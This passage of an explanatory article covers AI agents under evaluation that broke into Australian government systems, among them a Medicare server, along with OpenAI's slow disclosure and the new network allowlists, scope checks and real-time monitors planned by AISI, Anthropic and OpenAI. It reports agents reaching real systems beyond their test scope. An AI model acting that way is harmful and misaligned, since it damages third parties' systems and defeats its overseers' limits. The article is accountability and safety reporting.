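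An early warning is useful even if parts of it are wrong, because the owner can change passwords, close the gap and search its own logs for things the operator has missed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he explained the choice of mailbox by saying staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

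Kwon described OpenAI's disclosures as voluntary and said the company would support a framework that made them mandatory. Voluntary disclosure lets the organisation with the most to lose from publicity choose when to disclose. The owner of the affected system can't make an informed complaint about a late notice until it arrives. By December, the Australian government was preparing AI safety legislation for 2027, and the breach had strengthened the case for it. A government taskforce was also to consider whether anyone had committed a criminal offence.

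### New limits on the tests

AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber tests, which were its only evaluations without them. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. An allowlist that approved all of GitHub would be too broad, as Cowork's was, so AISI would have to let agents download tools from GitHub without letting them create accounts or post there.

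AISI is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. This removes one reason for an agent to look elsewhere, though it wouldn't have been enough in the runs where the instructions were complete.

All three operators have promised closer monitoring. AISI plans a system that monitors a test as it runs and can block actions outside its scope. Anthropic is expanding its continuous review of transcripts and will examine its testing partners more rigorously. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if a model misuses the internet.

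One case already bears on OpenAI's alarm. Kwon told the hearing that the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack the week before, within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, and the state could start repairs while the information was fresh. But the agent had still got in. An alarm reduces T, but if an intrusion takes an hour, only a system that blocks the action would keep the agent out.

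OpenAI is also reviewing earlier tests, going back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

Outsiders have checked little of this. Anthropic and AISI both said they intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, review their incidents. Anthropic was discussing giving METR access to all the transcripts and some access to the models, while AISI was still working out the scope of its review. About a month after its first account, Anthropic still described the review as planned. Until METR reports, the public must rely mainly on the operators' accounts of how many incidents there were and how the agents behaved.

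The Medicare case has had more outside scrutiny because Services Australia could examine its own server, and its staff confirmed the vulnerability. The released documents also let anyone compare OpenAI's statements with the dates. Neither the staff's confirmation nor the documents show whether OpenAI's new alarm would catch the next agent within the hour.
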